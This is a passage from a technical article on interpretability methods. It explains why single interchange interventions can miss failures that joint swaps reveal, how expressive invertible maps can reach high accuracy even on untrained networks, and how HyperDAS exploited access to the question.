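| A, then B | (1.18, 0.32) | 1.18 | 0.87 |
| B, then A | (1, 0.75) | 1 | 1.15 |
| Both changes computed from the base and added | (1.43, 0.75) | 1.43 | 1.37 |

When the edits are applied one after the other, the last edit brings its own variable to its target but moves the other variable off its target. Adding both changes at once, as in the formula for orthogonal blocks, overshoots both targets because each change also moves the activations partway along the other direction.

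For blocks of any size, the gap between the two orders is

(A then B) − (B then A) = P_A·P_B(h_sourceB − h_base) − P_B·P_A(h_sourceA − h_base)

This is zero for every base and every pair of sources only if P_A·P_B = 0, which means every direction in one block is at right angles to every direction in the other.

The point (1, 0.42) meets both targets. An experimenter can reach it by combining the two directions into one invertible map whose coordinates are the components along A and B. But combining them changes the single edits. Editing A alone now has to leave the component along B at 0, so the activations move to (1, −0.58) instead of (1, 0). Any earlier score for single interventions on A applied to a different edit, so the experimenter has to measure it again.

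How much this matters depends on how much the blocks overlap. Two random blocks of 32 directions in a space of 4,096 are almost at right angles. Trained blocks for related attributes probably overlap more. Even MDAS had trouble separating country from language, and two training runs that use the same information are likely to find similar directions. Geiger and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both avoid the problem by learning all the blocks inside one orthogonal matrix.

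### When single edits work and joint edits fail

Even if two edits together produce exactly the activations the experimenter intended, the remaining layers can still compute the wrong answer from them.

*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) identifies two parts of a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, that make the effects of two edits depend on each other. Self-attention, which moves information between tokens, multiplies activations together. Non-linear functions have a similar effect on edits made in different layers. If a later layer multiplies two activations a and b, and the edits add d1 to one and d2 to the other, the result is

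(a + d1)(b + d2) = ab + b·d1 + a·d2 + d1·d2

Single edits can measure the terms b·d1 and a·d2 but not the last term, which appears only when both edits are made together. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* deals with this by adding interventions one at a time and re-estimating the effects of the remaining candidates after each addition.

Many causal models predict interactions between variables, so an interaction is not in itself a fault. For example, if the output is "V1 and V2" and both variables are 0, changing either one alone to 1 leaves the output at 0, but changing both to 1 changes the output to 1. The network must have the same interactions as the causal model, and only joint interventions can test this.

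Here is an invented network that passes every single test and fails joint ones. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 only if both are 1. It stores the first input in a feature u1 and again in a copy c1, and the second input in u2 and c2. The output follows two rules:

- If u1 differs from c1 and u2 differs from c2, the output is "c1 and c2".
- Otherwise, the output is "u1 and u2".

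On ordinary inputs, the features always match their copies, so the network is right. Suppose a researcher assigns u1 to V1 and u2 to V2, and leaves the copies outside both blocks. A flip is a swap that changes a variable's value. The table compares the causal model's prediction with the network's output for every possible flip.

| Base | Flip V1: predicted, actual | Flip V2: predicted, actual | Flip both: predicted, actual |
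|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | **1, 0** |
| (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | **0, 1** |

All 8 single flips produce the predicted output. A single flip leaves one feature in agreement with its copy, so the network continues to use the features. After a double flip, the network gives the same output as it would without any edit. Only 2 of the 4 double flips therefore match the prediction, because in those two cases the unedited output happens to be the predicted one.

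*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a study of whether interpretability methods can single out one explanation of a network, defines IIA for each variable of the causal model. It interprets perfect scores on all the variables as meaning that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and in the causal model. Perfect scores don't show this if each score comes only from single swaps. This network has a perfect score for V1 and a perfect score for V2.

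Random sampling makes the failure look smaller. If the experimenter draws both sources at random, a source often has the same value as the base, so both features change in only a quarter of the joint interventions. The joint IIA is then 56 out of 64, or 87.5%. Pooling equal numbers of single and joint interventions gives an IIA of about 94%, which many researchers would read as a good match with a little noise.

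The example network is invented, but real networks can also hold the same information in several places, as the full replacements in Llama2-7B suggested. If the blocks in the invented network also included the copies, they would pass every joint test.

### Choosing tests that can fail

Some joint interventions can reveal much more than others. We can compare them by working out what the output would be if only some of the edits took effect. The table does this for flips of both variables, first for "V1 and V2" and then for an equality task, where the output is V1 == V2.

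| Task and base | Predicted | If neither edit takes effect | If only V1's does | If only V2's does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| and, (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| and, (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| and, (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| and, (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| equality, (0, 0) or (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| equality, (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For "and", the base (0, 0) is the best single test, because the network can output 1 only if both edits take effect. Each of the other three bases rules out some failures and misses others, but every type of failure gives a wrong output on at least one of them.

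In the equality task, flipping both variables never changes the predicted answer. For example, if both sides match and the flips make both stop matching, the two variables are still equal. An intervention that does nothing therefore passes every double-flip test. Double flips can detect a network in which one edit cancels the other, but not one in which the two edits cancel each other.

Suppose the network with stored copies computed V1 == V2 instead, and still switched to the copies when both features disagreed with them. After a double flip it would compare c1 with c2, which gives the same answer as comparing the two flipped features. Every single and joint intervention would give the right output, so IIA would be 100% even though the double flips had no effect. No choice of inputs could expose this. The experimenter would need a different output, such as the answer to a question about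 one of the two variables by itself.

Joint tests on equality are more informative with randomly drawn sources than with double flips alone. If each variable is true half the time, exactly one of them changes in half of the joint interventions, and then the predicted answer changes too. A null intervention gets those cases wrong and scores 50% overall. The same cases test whether overwriting one block with an equivalent value from another input disturbs the edit to the other block. For "and", with all four inputs equally likely, a null intervention scores 62.5% on random joint interventions, so the invented network's 87.5% is less impressive than it looks. The null score needs to come from the same joint tests, because it is 75% for single swaps in this task.

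Tasks with many possible answers make it easier to choose good tests. Suppose the causal model adds two numbers, and the base is 2 + 5. One edit takes the first number from the source 4 + 1, and another takes the second number from the source 3 + 9. The predicted answer after both edits is 4 + 9 = 13. If neither edit took effect, the answer would be 7. If only the first did, it would be 9, and if only the second did, it would be 11. Copying everything from one of the sources would give 5 or 12. All six answers are different, so a single wrong answer can show what went wrong.

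When each question is about a single attribute, as in RAVEL, its answer depends on only one of the edited variables. After a joint edit of continent and language, the experimenter therefore has to ask about both. A correct answer about the continent shows that the continent edit still works when language is also edited, but not that the language edit works.

### Joint swaps in distributed alignment search

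Geiger and colleagues included joint interventions when they introduced DAS. For causal models with two variables, their program randomly chooses whether each training example replaces both variables, using two sources, or only one, using one source. For hierarchical equality, they generated 640,000 such examples to train the matrix and 19,200 to test it.

In Geiger and colleagues' second task with two variables, the network has to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs from it in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". Negation reverses the relation, so people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. The causal model has one variable for whether the first word implies the second and one for whether the sentences contain a negation. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an earlier language model with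 768 activations per token, until it solved the task perfectly. They looked for both variables at the one token that BERT uses for its final classification.

The table shows IIA in percent for each two-variable model and for a simpler model with one variable, either the left equality or the relation between the words. As in their other results, these are the best of three runs.

| Task | Layer | Coordinates per variable | Two variables, single and joint swaps | One variable, single swaps |
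|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality (16 neurons) | 1 | 1 | 88 | 85 |
| Hierarchical equality (16 neurons) | 1 | 2 | 97 | 85 |
| Hierarchical equality (16 neurons) | 1 | 8 | 100 | 90 |
| Entailment | 7 | 256 | 67 | 91 |
| Entailment | 9 | 256 | 100 | 100 |
| Entailment | 11 | 256 | 86 | 100 |

Geiger and colleagues report one IIA for single and joint swaps together. If that score is 100%, almost none of the joint swaps can have failed, but a lower score could include many joint failures. For example, if half of the interventions were joint and every single swap succeeded, an overall score of 97% would mean that 94% of the joint swaps succeeded, and a score of 88% would mean that only 76% did. For entailment at layer 11, adding the negation variable lowers the score from 100% to 86%. Either the network no longer stores the negation in a form that a rotation can isolate, or the two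 edits interfere with each other. Separate scores for single swaps of each variable and for joint swaps would have distinguished these explanations.

Searching for two variables together did not make hierarchical equality harder. The rotation that reached 100% for both equalities should also reach about 100% for the left equality alone, since single swaps of the left equality were part of its training. Yet the search for the left equality alone stopped at 90% with a block of the same size. A rotation existed that would have done better, and training on one variable failed to find it. (Sutter and colleagues later used hierarchical equality to test invertible neural networks as well.)

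Both tasks share the weakness of the equality example. In the entailment task, changing either the relation between the words or the negation reverses the answer, so changing both leaves it the same. Flipping both therefore can't reveal a network in which the two edits, when made together, fail to change either variable.

For hierarchical equality with eight coordinates per variable, the two blocks fill the layer's 16 neurons, so a joint swap leaves nothing from the base. Later layers receive only the two sources' values and cannot recover the base's values from a stored copy. The perfect score is therefore stronger evidence than it would be with smaller blocks. In BERT, the two blocks cover 512 of the 768 coordinates at one token, so later layers can still read the base's information from the remaining coordinates and from other tokens.

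Even perfect agreement on single and joint swaps does not show how the network represents a variable. Geiger and colleagues investigated this by training a second rotation inside the blocks they had found. In the entailment task, half of the block for the relation between the words held the identity of one of those words, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. They concluded that the block contains the two words and that the network can work out the relation from them later. When they ran the same search inside the block for the left equality, they found nothing, with an IIA of about 51%.

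### Two variables in Alpaca

Boundless DAS, the extension that Wu and colleagues applied to Alpaca, can also represent several variables in one rotation. It arranges the rotated coordinates in a row and learns the boundaries of a block for each variable. Early in training the boundaries are soft, so a coordinate near one of them takes a weighted mixture of base and source values. The boundaries then sharpen, and for the final evaluation each coordinate belongs to at most one block, so the order of the edits makes no difference. For simplicity, Wu and colleagues gave all variables in a causal model blocks of the same size.

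Wu and colleagues' formula allows a separate source for each variable, but their experiments never used more than one source at a time. In the model with two variables, one for each price bound, some examples replace the check against the lower bound and others replace the check against the upper bound. The best IIA was 86%, compared with 90% for a model with only the lower bound. They attribute the slightly lower scores to the fact that aligning two variables at once is harder. Because each example replaces only one check, these scores measure only whether one rotation can hold both variables and whether each swap works alone.

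Joint tests would have been informative here, because Alpaca should answer "yes" only if both checks are true. The best test for such a task starts from a base where both variables are false, but no such input exists because a price can't be both below the lower bound and above the upper one. Inputs do exist for the other three combinations, and tests starting from them would together detect a network in which neither edit, or only one of them, takes effect. One of these tests takes a price between the bounds and sets both checks to false. The causal model predicts "no", but the edits would put Alpaca in a state that no real price could produce, so a wrong answer would be weaker evidence against the causal model than in the other two tests, where the edited values also occur together on real inputs.

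Recent studies still use single swaps. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which applies DAS to how language models choose pronouns, gives the general formula for any number of sources but describes each of its interventions as having one base and one source. When training also uses only single swaps, joint swaps are a particularly useful test because the training error does not measure how well the map handles them.

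## How an expressive map can supply the answer itself

How far a map can go wrong on tests left out of its training depends on how much it can compute. An expressive map can compute the right answer itself and then produce an activation that makes the network's later layers output that answer. Sutter and colleagues used such a map to prove that an unrestricted map can reach perfect IIA. They also trained invertible neural networks to see how often this happens in practice.

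### What the theorem assumes

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. It is possible to list the inputs one after another. This holds for text, because there are finitely many texts of each length, and for digital images. It fails for inputs made of arbitrary real numbers.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer retains the whole input.
3. In every layer and for every possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the network give that answer without a tie. No real input has to produce this setting.
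4. The network is large enough for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own coordinate, the layers come in an order that fits the order of the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one coordinate to spare.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Although ordinary layers can discard information, Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random initial weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1, provided that its numbers have unlimited precision. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) makes the claim for language models in general. For the small network that solves hierarchical equality, Sutter and colleagues ran 1.28 million random inputs, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same activations. The third assumption can fail in a language model with a large vocabulary, because the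 model may be unable to rank some words first. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare.

If all five assumptions hold, then for any algorithm that solves the task, there is an invertible map for each layer and a block for each variable such that the network and the algorithm agree after every interchange intervention, including interventions on any set of variables at once. They agree on the values of the variables as well as the final answer, which is the stricter comparison that Lorenz and Tull require.

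The algorithm can be one that the network almost certainly doesn't use. For hierarchical equality, it could be the rival model that stores x1 and does all the comparisons at the end, which scored about chance when the map was a rotation.

### How the proof works

Suppose a network adds two numbers, and the causal model has one variable for each number. The base input is 2 + 3. Source A, 6 + 1, supplies the first number, and source B, 4 + 5, supplies the second. The causal model predicts 6 + 3 = 9 if only the first number changes, 2 + 5 = 7 if only the second does, and 6 + 5 = 11 if both do. For simplicity, suppose the map has three coordinates, one for each variable and one extra.

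The map first gives every input its own code in every coordinate. Each of source A's three coordinates then identifies the whole input 6 + 1. This is possible because different inputs have different activations and there are more real numbers than inputs. Without an edit, all three coordinates hold the code of the same input. The inverse map turns them back into the network's usual activations, and the network answers 5.

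Replacing the first variable leaves the codes for 6 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 3. No real input produces this combination, so we can choose where the inverse map sends it. The three codes show which input supplied each variable, which is enough to work out that the algorithm's answer is 9. By the third assumption, some activation makes the network output 9. Activations close enough to it also give 9, so we can choose one that the inverse map doesn't use for anything else.

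The proof does the same for every other combination. For example, the map sends the codes for 6 + 1, 4 + 5 and 2 + 3, which come from a joint intervention, to an activation that makes the network output 11. The proof then extends the map to all points that no intervention reaches and repeats the construction layer by layer.

The resulting map is a lookup table of answers. When an edited run should output 9, the network only has to process an activation that was chosen because it produces 9. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, because building the map requires complete knowledge of the network and all its activations. The proof shows that the map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it or that a map trained on some inputs would work on others.

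The proof uses the fifth assumption only for runs whose activations match those of an unedited input. When the base and the sources differ, every swap creates a new combination of codes, and the map can supply the right answer even if the network gets the base input wrong. IIA usually counts only interventions that replace something, so a network that cannot do the task at all could get an IIA close to 100%.

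*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable. It therefore also requires that each concept be computable from its own block of coordinates. The map in the proof satisfies this requirement too, because any variable is computable from a block that identifies the whole input.

Philosophers encountered a similar problem much earlier. Some had proposed that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping from its states to the computation's states preserves the steps between them. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, many philosophers came to think this was too easy to satisfy after a series of "triviality arguments". David Chalmers responded by requiring that the system divide into parts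 whose causal relations match those of the computation. Interchange interventions test for such a match, but the theorem shows that an unrestricted map can nearly always define parts that pass. Geiger, Harding and Icard warn that looser limits on the mapping may admit too many claims about what a system represents.

### A map that does the addition

A much smaller map than the one in the proof can also supply answers. In the following invented network, a single step of a reversible residual network is enough. The layer under study has five activations: the numbers x and y, their copies c and d, and the sum s = x + y. The later layers use only s, which they output. The network has therefore finished adding by this layer, and swapping x or y in the original coordinates does not change the output.

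The map leaves x, y, c and d as they are and replaces s with

t = s − (x + y) − λ(x − c)(y − d)

where λ is a number that training can adjust. The inverse is

s = t + (x + y) + λ(x − c)(y − d)

On every real input, x equals c and y equals d, so t is 0. Suppose a researcher assigns x to the variable for the first number and y to the variable for the second, and leaves c, d and t outside both blocks.

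| Edit | x, y | c, d | Network's answer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 5 | 5 |
| First number from 6 + 1 | 6, 3 | 2, 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Second number from 4 + 5 | 2, 5 | 2, 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Both | 6, 5 | 2, 3 | 11 + 8λ | 11 |

Swaps made one at a time always give the predicted answer, so IIA on single swaps is 100%. The inverse map does the addition in these runs, because the network has no addition left to do.

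λ has no effect on the single swaps, since each leaves one of the two brackets at zero. Training on single swaps therefore gives the same error for every λ and never adjusts λ. The joint swap gives 11 if λ is 0 and 19 if λ is 1. If λ is −0.25, it gives 9, as though only the first edit had worked.

An invertible neural network has many more parameters, and training on single swaps can likewise leave many aspects of its behavior on joint swaps undetermined. Its answers to joint swaps then depend on its starting values and on how training proceeds, so they may be right or wrong.

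When λ is 0, the map is linear, because a linear map can do addition. An invertible neural network can also compute rules that no linear map can, such as whether two objects are equal.

### Side effects that training ignores

Training only on the cause objective also does not ensure isolation. If the map is an orthogonal matrix, overwriting a block of 32 coordinates can move the activations only along 32 directions. An expressive map allows the same edit to change all 4,096 activations, just as overwriting x changed s in the example.

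Suppose such a map is trained to change Paris's continent to Tokyo's. The training error depends only on whether the model completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia". The map could achieve this by producing an activation close to Tokyo's, one close to Seoul's, or one that no city produces. The model might then complete "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan", "South Korea" or something meaningless.

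The isolation terms in MDAS penalize these side effects, at least for the attributes covered in training. They also make it harder for the map to supply the answers. The theorem is about a map that acts on a layer's activations at every token, but RAVEL edits only the activations at the city's name. In a model such as Llama2-7B, these depend only on the text up to that point, so they are identical in "Paris is in the continent of" and "Paris is in the country of".

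A map at this token therefore has no information about which question will follow. It has to produce one activation from which the later layers get "Asia" for the first prompt and "France" for the second. Such an activation may not exist. If it does, the later layers can at least handle the two attributes separately. The constraint is weaker for prompts such as "People in Paris speak", where part of the question comes before the name.

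### Three kinds of map on the same network

Sutter and colleagues repeated the hierarchical equality experiments of Geiger and colleagues with maps of increasing flexibility. Each of the four objects was a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, and the network had three layers of 16 neurons. It solved the task with more than 99% accuracy. They compared three kinds of map:

- The identity map keeps the original neurons as coordinates. A greedy search builds the blocks by repeatedly adding the neuron that lowers the error most.
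- The orthogonal matrix is the map used in DAS.
- The invertible neural network is a reversible residual network with ten layers.

They trained each map on 1.28 million interventions and measured IIA on 10,000 new ones, using ten random seeds. Each equality was true half the time, so a null intervention would score about 50%.

The identity map generally did worst. With the orthogonal matrix, IIA was high in the first layer and much lower in the third, for both the model with two equalities and the model with only the left equality. This matches the original results, which suggested that the third layer no longer stores the equalities in a form that a rotation can isolate. With the invertible network, IIA was close to 100% in all three layers, which removed the difference between layers that had seemed to show where the network computes the equalities.

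This result alone doesn't show that the invertible network is misleading, because the third layer might store the equalities non-linearly, and then the more flexible map's result would be correct. Settling this requires a network whose algorithm is known, and Sutter and colleagues built two.

The task for these networks has six objects. The correct output is

(x1 == x2 and x3 == x4) or (x3 == x4 and x5 == x6)

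One algorithm follows the formula as written. It has a variable for each expression in parentheses and combines the two with "or". Another uses the factored form, x3 == x4 and (x1 == x2 or x5 == x6). It has one variable for whether x3 equals x4 and one for whether at least one of the other pairs matches. The two algorithms always give the same output as each other.

Sutter and colleagues trained two networks, one to use each algorithm. During training, they performed interchange interventions on fixed groups of neurons in the second layer and adjusted the network's weights until its answers matched the chosen algorithm's. They then froze the weights and tested both algorithms on both networks. The table gives the approximate IIA in percent at the second layer, where a null intervention would score about 50%.

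| Network trained to use | Algorithm tested | Identity map or orthogonal matrix | Invertible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | As written | 100 | 100 |
| As written | Factored | 75 | nearly 100 |
| Factored | Factored | 100 | 100 |
| Factored | As written | 65 | 100 |

The two simpler maps correctly identify the algorithm that each network was trained to use. With the invertible network as the map, both algorithms get almost the same IIA, so the score can't distinguish them. This is the clearest evidence in the study that an expressive map can hide a real difference. Training a network to use one algorithm doesn't strictly rule out a non-linear trace of the other, but a test that almost any trace can satisfy doesn't show which algorithm the network relies on.

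### Networks that cannot do the task

The right conclusion is also known for an untrained network, since its random weights implement no algorithm for the task. Sutter and colleagues tested hierarchical equality on such a network, using the first layer and eight coordinates per variable. Their most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80%. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually reached similar IIA. Increasing the map's hidden size or the block size also raised IIA.

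This score is well above chance, but it mixes single and joint swaps. A third of the interventions replaced the left equality, a third the right, and a third both. If all the single swaps succeeded and the joint swaps were at chance, IIA would be 83%. The result shows that the map can supply many answers for an untrained network, but it doesn't show that the map can do this for joint swaps.

Sutter and colleagues found even higher scores in language models. They used four Pythia models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, for which checkpoints from throughout training are available. The task was indirect object identification, in which a model has to complete a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". Only the two largest models learn to do this.

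The causal model has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. In the example, Juana is A and Kristi is B, so the order is ABBA and the right answer is "Juana". Replacing the variable with its value from an ABAB text should change the answer to "Kristi". The test compares only the two names, so chance accuracy is 50%. The maps acted on the middle layer, used a block of half its coordinates, and were trained for two passes over a million interventions.

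With the invertible network, IIA was 100% for untrained models of all four sizes. These scores were measured on new sentences, but they depended on names that had appeared in the map's training data. IIA was also high for the fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task, though it was lower than for their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of these small models become concentrated along a few directions late in training, which makes the input harder to recover.

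These results fit the role of the fifth assumption in the proof. The later layers of an untrained model don't compute the right name, but some activations make them score one name higher and others make them score the other higher. The map therefore has to compute which name is right and produce an activation that makes the later layers score it higher. The map's training also looked like learning a new task. For the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the error barely changed between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then suddenly fell.

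The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task around step 3,000 of its training. An eight-layer map reached nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the untrained one. A four-layer map did about as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training. The orthogonal matrix came close to 100% only for the fully trained model, and its IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy. The eight-layer map's IIA is therefore uninformative here, because it is nearly perfect whether or not the model can do the task.

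Most of these results held when Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five versions of the 410-million-parameter model with different random seeds. One version never learned the task, and in another, which did learn it, even the invertible network failed to reach a high IIA. They attribute that failure mainly to poor training of the map, since they had not tuned its settings extensively.

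### An algorithm the map could not fit

The invertible network also failed on the hierarchical equality algorithm that stores x1. IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. The theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist, but it doesn't strictly apply here because the inputs are real numbers and cannot be listed. Sutter and colleagues looked for a more practical reason for the failure.

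They first measured IIA on the training examples themselves. It never rose above 55% with all 1.28 million examples but exceeded 99% with only 1,000. The map could memorize a small set of answers but lacked the capacity for the full set. They then checked whether the network discards the identity of x1 and found that different inputs kept different activations.

Distances between activations help explain why the full set is so hard. Among the raw inputs, the closest pairs with the same values for both equalities were about 0.085 apart, compared with 0.16 for the closest pairs with different values. By the third layer, these distances were about 0.0003 and 0.015. The network had pushed together inputs with the same equality values. After a swap of x1, the algorithm has to check whether the source's x1 equals the base's x2, so the map would need to recover exact objects from almost identical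 activations.

Results from partly trained networks support this explanation. In the first half of the network's training, the map had some success with this algorithm, especially in the third layer, but this success faded as training continued.

The failure shows that the maps researchers train are less powerful than the one in the proof. A ten-layer invertible network can compute equalities and combine them, but it cannot store answers for over a million interventions. Its IIA can therefore still depend on what is easy to recover from the network being studied. But being able to recover a variable doesn't show that the network uses it, because the order of the names could also be recovered from the untrained Pythia models.

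Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map can miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, while a sufficiently flexible map can find variables that the network doesn't use. They know of no principled rule for how complex a map should be. Researchers who use probes never settled the same argument about complex classifiers, which can learn a task instead of revealing what a network represents. Even the orthogonal matrix's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the matrix had also learned part of the task.

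### When the checks are part of training

The theorem covers joint interventions, so it gives no reason to expect an expressive map trained on them to fail them. The experiments on the two-equality model support this. They used the same mix of single and joint swaps for training and testing, and a third of the swaps were joint, so an overall IIA of 99% would mean that at most 3% of the joint swaps had failed. The near-perfect scores in the third layer therefore include joint swaps, even though the orthogonal matrix does badly in that layer.

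The six-object task used the same proportions. On this task, the invertible network reached about 100% even for the algorithm that the network being studied had not been trained to use, so it passed both the single and the joint tests for the wrong algorithm.

The same reasoning applies to isolation. In MIB's version of RAVEL, checking that Paris is still in France after swapping the continent is an ordinary interchange intervention, and the theorem covers it if the map acts on the whole layer. If the training error includes isolation, a high isolate score from an expressive map can mean that the map has learned to preserve the other answers rather than that the network stores the attributes separately. Editing only a single token limits the map's ability to do this, but Sutter and colleagues did not test by how much.

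We should therefore expect expressive maps to fail the two checks only on tests that their training left out. Even then, failure is likely only to the extent that training doesn't determine the map's behavior, and a map can pass by luck, as the one in the addition example does when λ is 0. Sutter and colleagues tested on new inputs but used the same kinds of intervention as in training, so their scores don't show how a map trained only on single swaps would do on joint ones. To find out, a researcher would have to train the map without joint swaps and then compare its joint IIA with its single-swap IIA on the same inputs.

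## How a method can pass the checks without finding the variable

Cause and isolate scores are informative about a block only if the experimenter makes the same edit whatever the prompt asks. A method that has access to the question can edit the activations for some questions and not others, and so get good cause and isolate scores without separating the attributes. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *HyperDAS* with a method that uses a second neural network to choose where to intervene.

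### A network that chooses the edit

With DAS, the researcher has to decide which token to edit or try every candidate. For RAVEL, the usual choice is the last token of the entity's name, such as "nna" in "Vienna", but this is not the best place for every entity. HyperDAS automates the choice with a hypernetwork, a network whose output sets the parameters of another computation. The hypernetwork receives a description of the attribute, such as "the country of a city", and the activations from every layer of the target model on both the base and the source input. It then works in three steps:

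1. It scores every pairing of a base token with a source token, along with the option of leaving each base token unedited.
2. It computes a vector v and uses it to choose the block. The directions are R = R′(I − 2vvᵀ/vᵀv), where R′ is a set of 128 orthogonal directions that is the same for every input. The factor in brackets is a reflection, so the new directions are still at right angles to each other.
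3. It copies the source's values along these directions into the chosen base tokens, as in DAS.

Each edit is linear, but an eight-layer transformer selects the tokens and directions, and its selection depends partly on the base prompt. This makes the whole procedure much more flexible than a fixed rotation.

### Editing only when the question matches

In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the base is "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the country of", the source is "I love Paris", and the attribute to change is the latitude. The answer should remain "Austria". The method is meant to achieve this by editing directions that hold the latitude and nothing about the country. It can do so much more easily by comparing the description with the prompt, detecting that they concern different attributes, and making no edit.

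The table extends the example to other combinations.

| Attribute to change | Prompt asks for | Right answer | Edit under the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Country | France | any edit that produces "France" |
| Latitude | Country | Austria | none |
| Language | Language | French | any edit that produces "French" |
| Country | Language | German | none |

Under this shortcut, the isolate score is 100% wherever the target model answers the base prompt correctly, because no edit is made in the isolation tests. The edits in the cause tests can have any side effects, since no test measures them. The hypernetwork could copy everything about Paris into Vienna, using the same block for every attribute. This method could get a disentangle score close to 100, compared with about 50 for a null intervention, yet we would learn nothing from it about how the model stores countries or latitudes.

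Sun and colleagues report that HyperDAS learned this shortcut when it had access to the question. In one of their examples, it made no edit because the prompt was about a different attribute.

### Hiding the question and restricting the edit

Sun and colleagues' main remedy was to mask the question. They hid every base token from the first mention of the attribute onward, so the hypernetwork could neither read nor edit them. In the Vienna example, this hides "country of". The choice of edit can then depend on the attribute to change and on the city, but not directly on the question.

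They also restricted how the hypernetwork pairs tokens. During training, each base token can receive a weighted mixture of several source tokens, because gradient descent requires smoothly varying choices. An extra loss term penalizes any source token whose weights across the base tokens sum to more than 1. At test time, a pair is kept only if its score is the highest in both its row and its column of the score table, so each token has at most one partner.

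Sun and colleagues trained three versions of HyperDAS on occupations, with no penalty, a moderate penalty and a heavy one. With weighted mixtures, all three had a disentangle score of about 94, but only the moderate version had a pattern of edits that a researcher could interpret. Without the penalty, HyperDAS copied the last token of the source's name into most of the base tokens, and this stopped working once each token could have only one partner. With the heavy penalty, it blended all the source's activations together and failed completely under the same restriction. HyperDAS's main result for occupations, with one-to-one pairing, is only about 75, so even a moderate penalty probably leaves some dependence on mixtures.

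The third remedy was to treat the base and the source symmetrically. If a token holds an attribute, that token should be the right place to both read and overwrite it. But for three-token city names, the unrestricted version read from the last token in at least 95% of source prompts and usually wrote to the second-to-last token in the base. Sun and colleagues therefore trained another version, randomly swapping the order of the base and the source when scoring pairs. This symmetric version favored the last token for both reading and writing.

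### What HyperDAS scored

The table compares these versions in Llama3-8B with MDAS, the linear method trained on both cause and isolation. Each cell gives the cause score, then the isolate score. Every method uses its best layer between 10 and 15, and all HyperDAS versions have the question masked.

| Entity type | MDAS | HyperDAS, asymmetric | HyperDAS, symmetric | HyperDAS, symmetric, one model for all types |
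|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 55.8, 77.9 | 70.8, 93.9 | 76.9, 90.9 | 16.8, 94.7 |
| Nobel laureate | 56.0, 93.5 | 55.4, 95.1 | 59.2, 88.4 | 2.0, 98.8 |
| Occupation | 50.7, 88.1 | 50.4, 99.1 | 47.1, 89.1 | 6.1, 97.3 |
| Physical object | 85.0, 97.9 | 92.7, 97.2 | 94.8, 97.5 | 21.6, 99.3 |
| Verb | 74.3, 79.6 | 93.0, 98.9 | 42.3, 82.9 | 13.6, 97.8 |
| Average disentangle score | 76.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 | 54.8 |

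These scores are higher than those for Llama2-7B partly because the test is easier. For verbs, it covers only the past tense and the third-person singular and leaves out the definition and pronunciation.

The asymmetric version's average lead of almost 9 points over MDAS comes mostly from verbs, where it gains 19 points, and cities, where it gains about 15, while for Nobel laureates it gains only half a point. Requiring symmetry removes nearly all of the average lead because the score for verbs falls from 96 to 63. For cities and physical objects, the symmetric version does slightly better than the asymmetric one. The improvement for cities therefore doesn't depend on reading from one token and writing to another, though the improvement for verbs may.

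The version in the last column fails differently from the shortcut: it left almost every answer unchanged, including the ones it was supposed to change. For Nobel laureates, its cause score of 2.0 and isolate score of 98.8 average to 50.4, about the same as a null intervention. Its overall average of 54.8 is only slightly higher. An asymmetric model trained on all five types did far better, at about 81.

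Sun and colleagues also trained a version for cities that replaces the whole activation at the chosen tokens instead of 128 directions. If this version could still identify the question despite the mask, it could easily score well by replacing everything when the question matches and nothing when it does not. But its cause score was 0.8 and its isolate score was 97.4. This suggests that the mask removed most of the information about the question, although the training could also have failed for another reason.

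They also removed the parts of the hypernetwork that attend to the target model's activations when it encodes the attribute. The cause score for cities fell by less than 3 points, to 68.2, but the isolate score fell by 10 points, to 83.9. Some of the prompt before the mask can still hint at the question, and the hypernetwork may have used this to avoid editing. It may also have adapted its block to the particular city, which would be a legitimate way to improve isolation. The failure of the version that replaces whole activations makes the second explanation more likely.

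HyperDAS seems to choose different blocks for different attributes. The vectors v for the same attribute are more similar to each other than to those for other attributes, and they would not need to be if the method relied only on deciding when to edit. Latitude and longitude are an exception, because their vectors are very similar.

### When the shortcut is available

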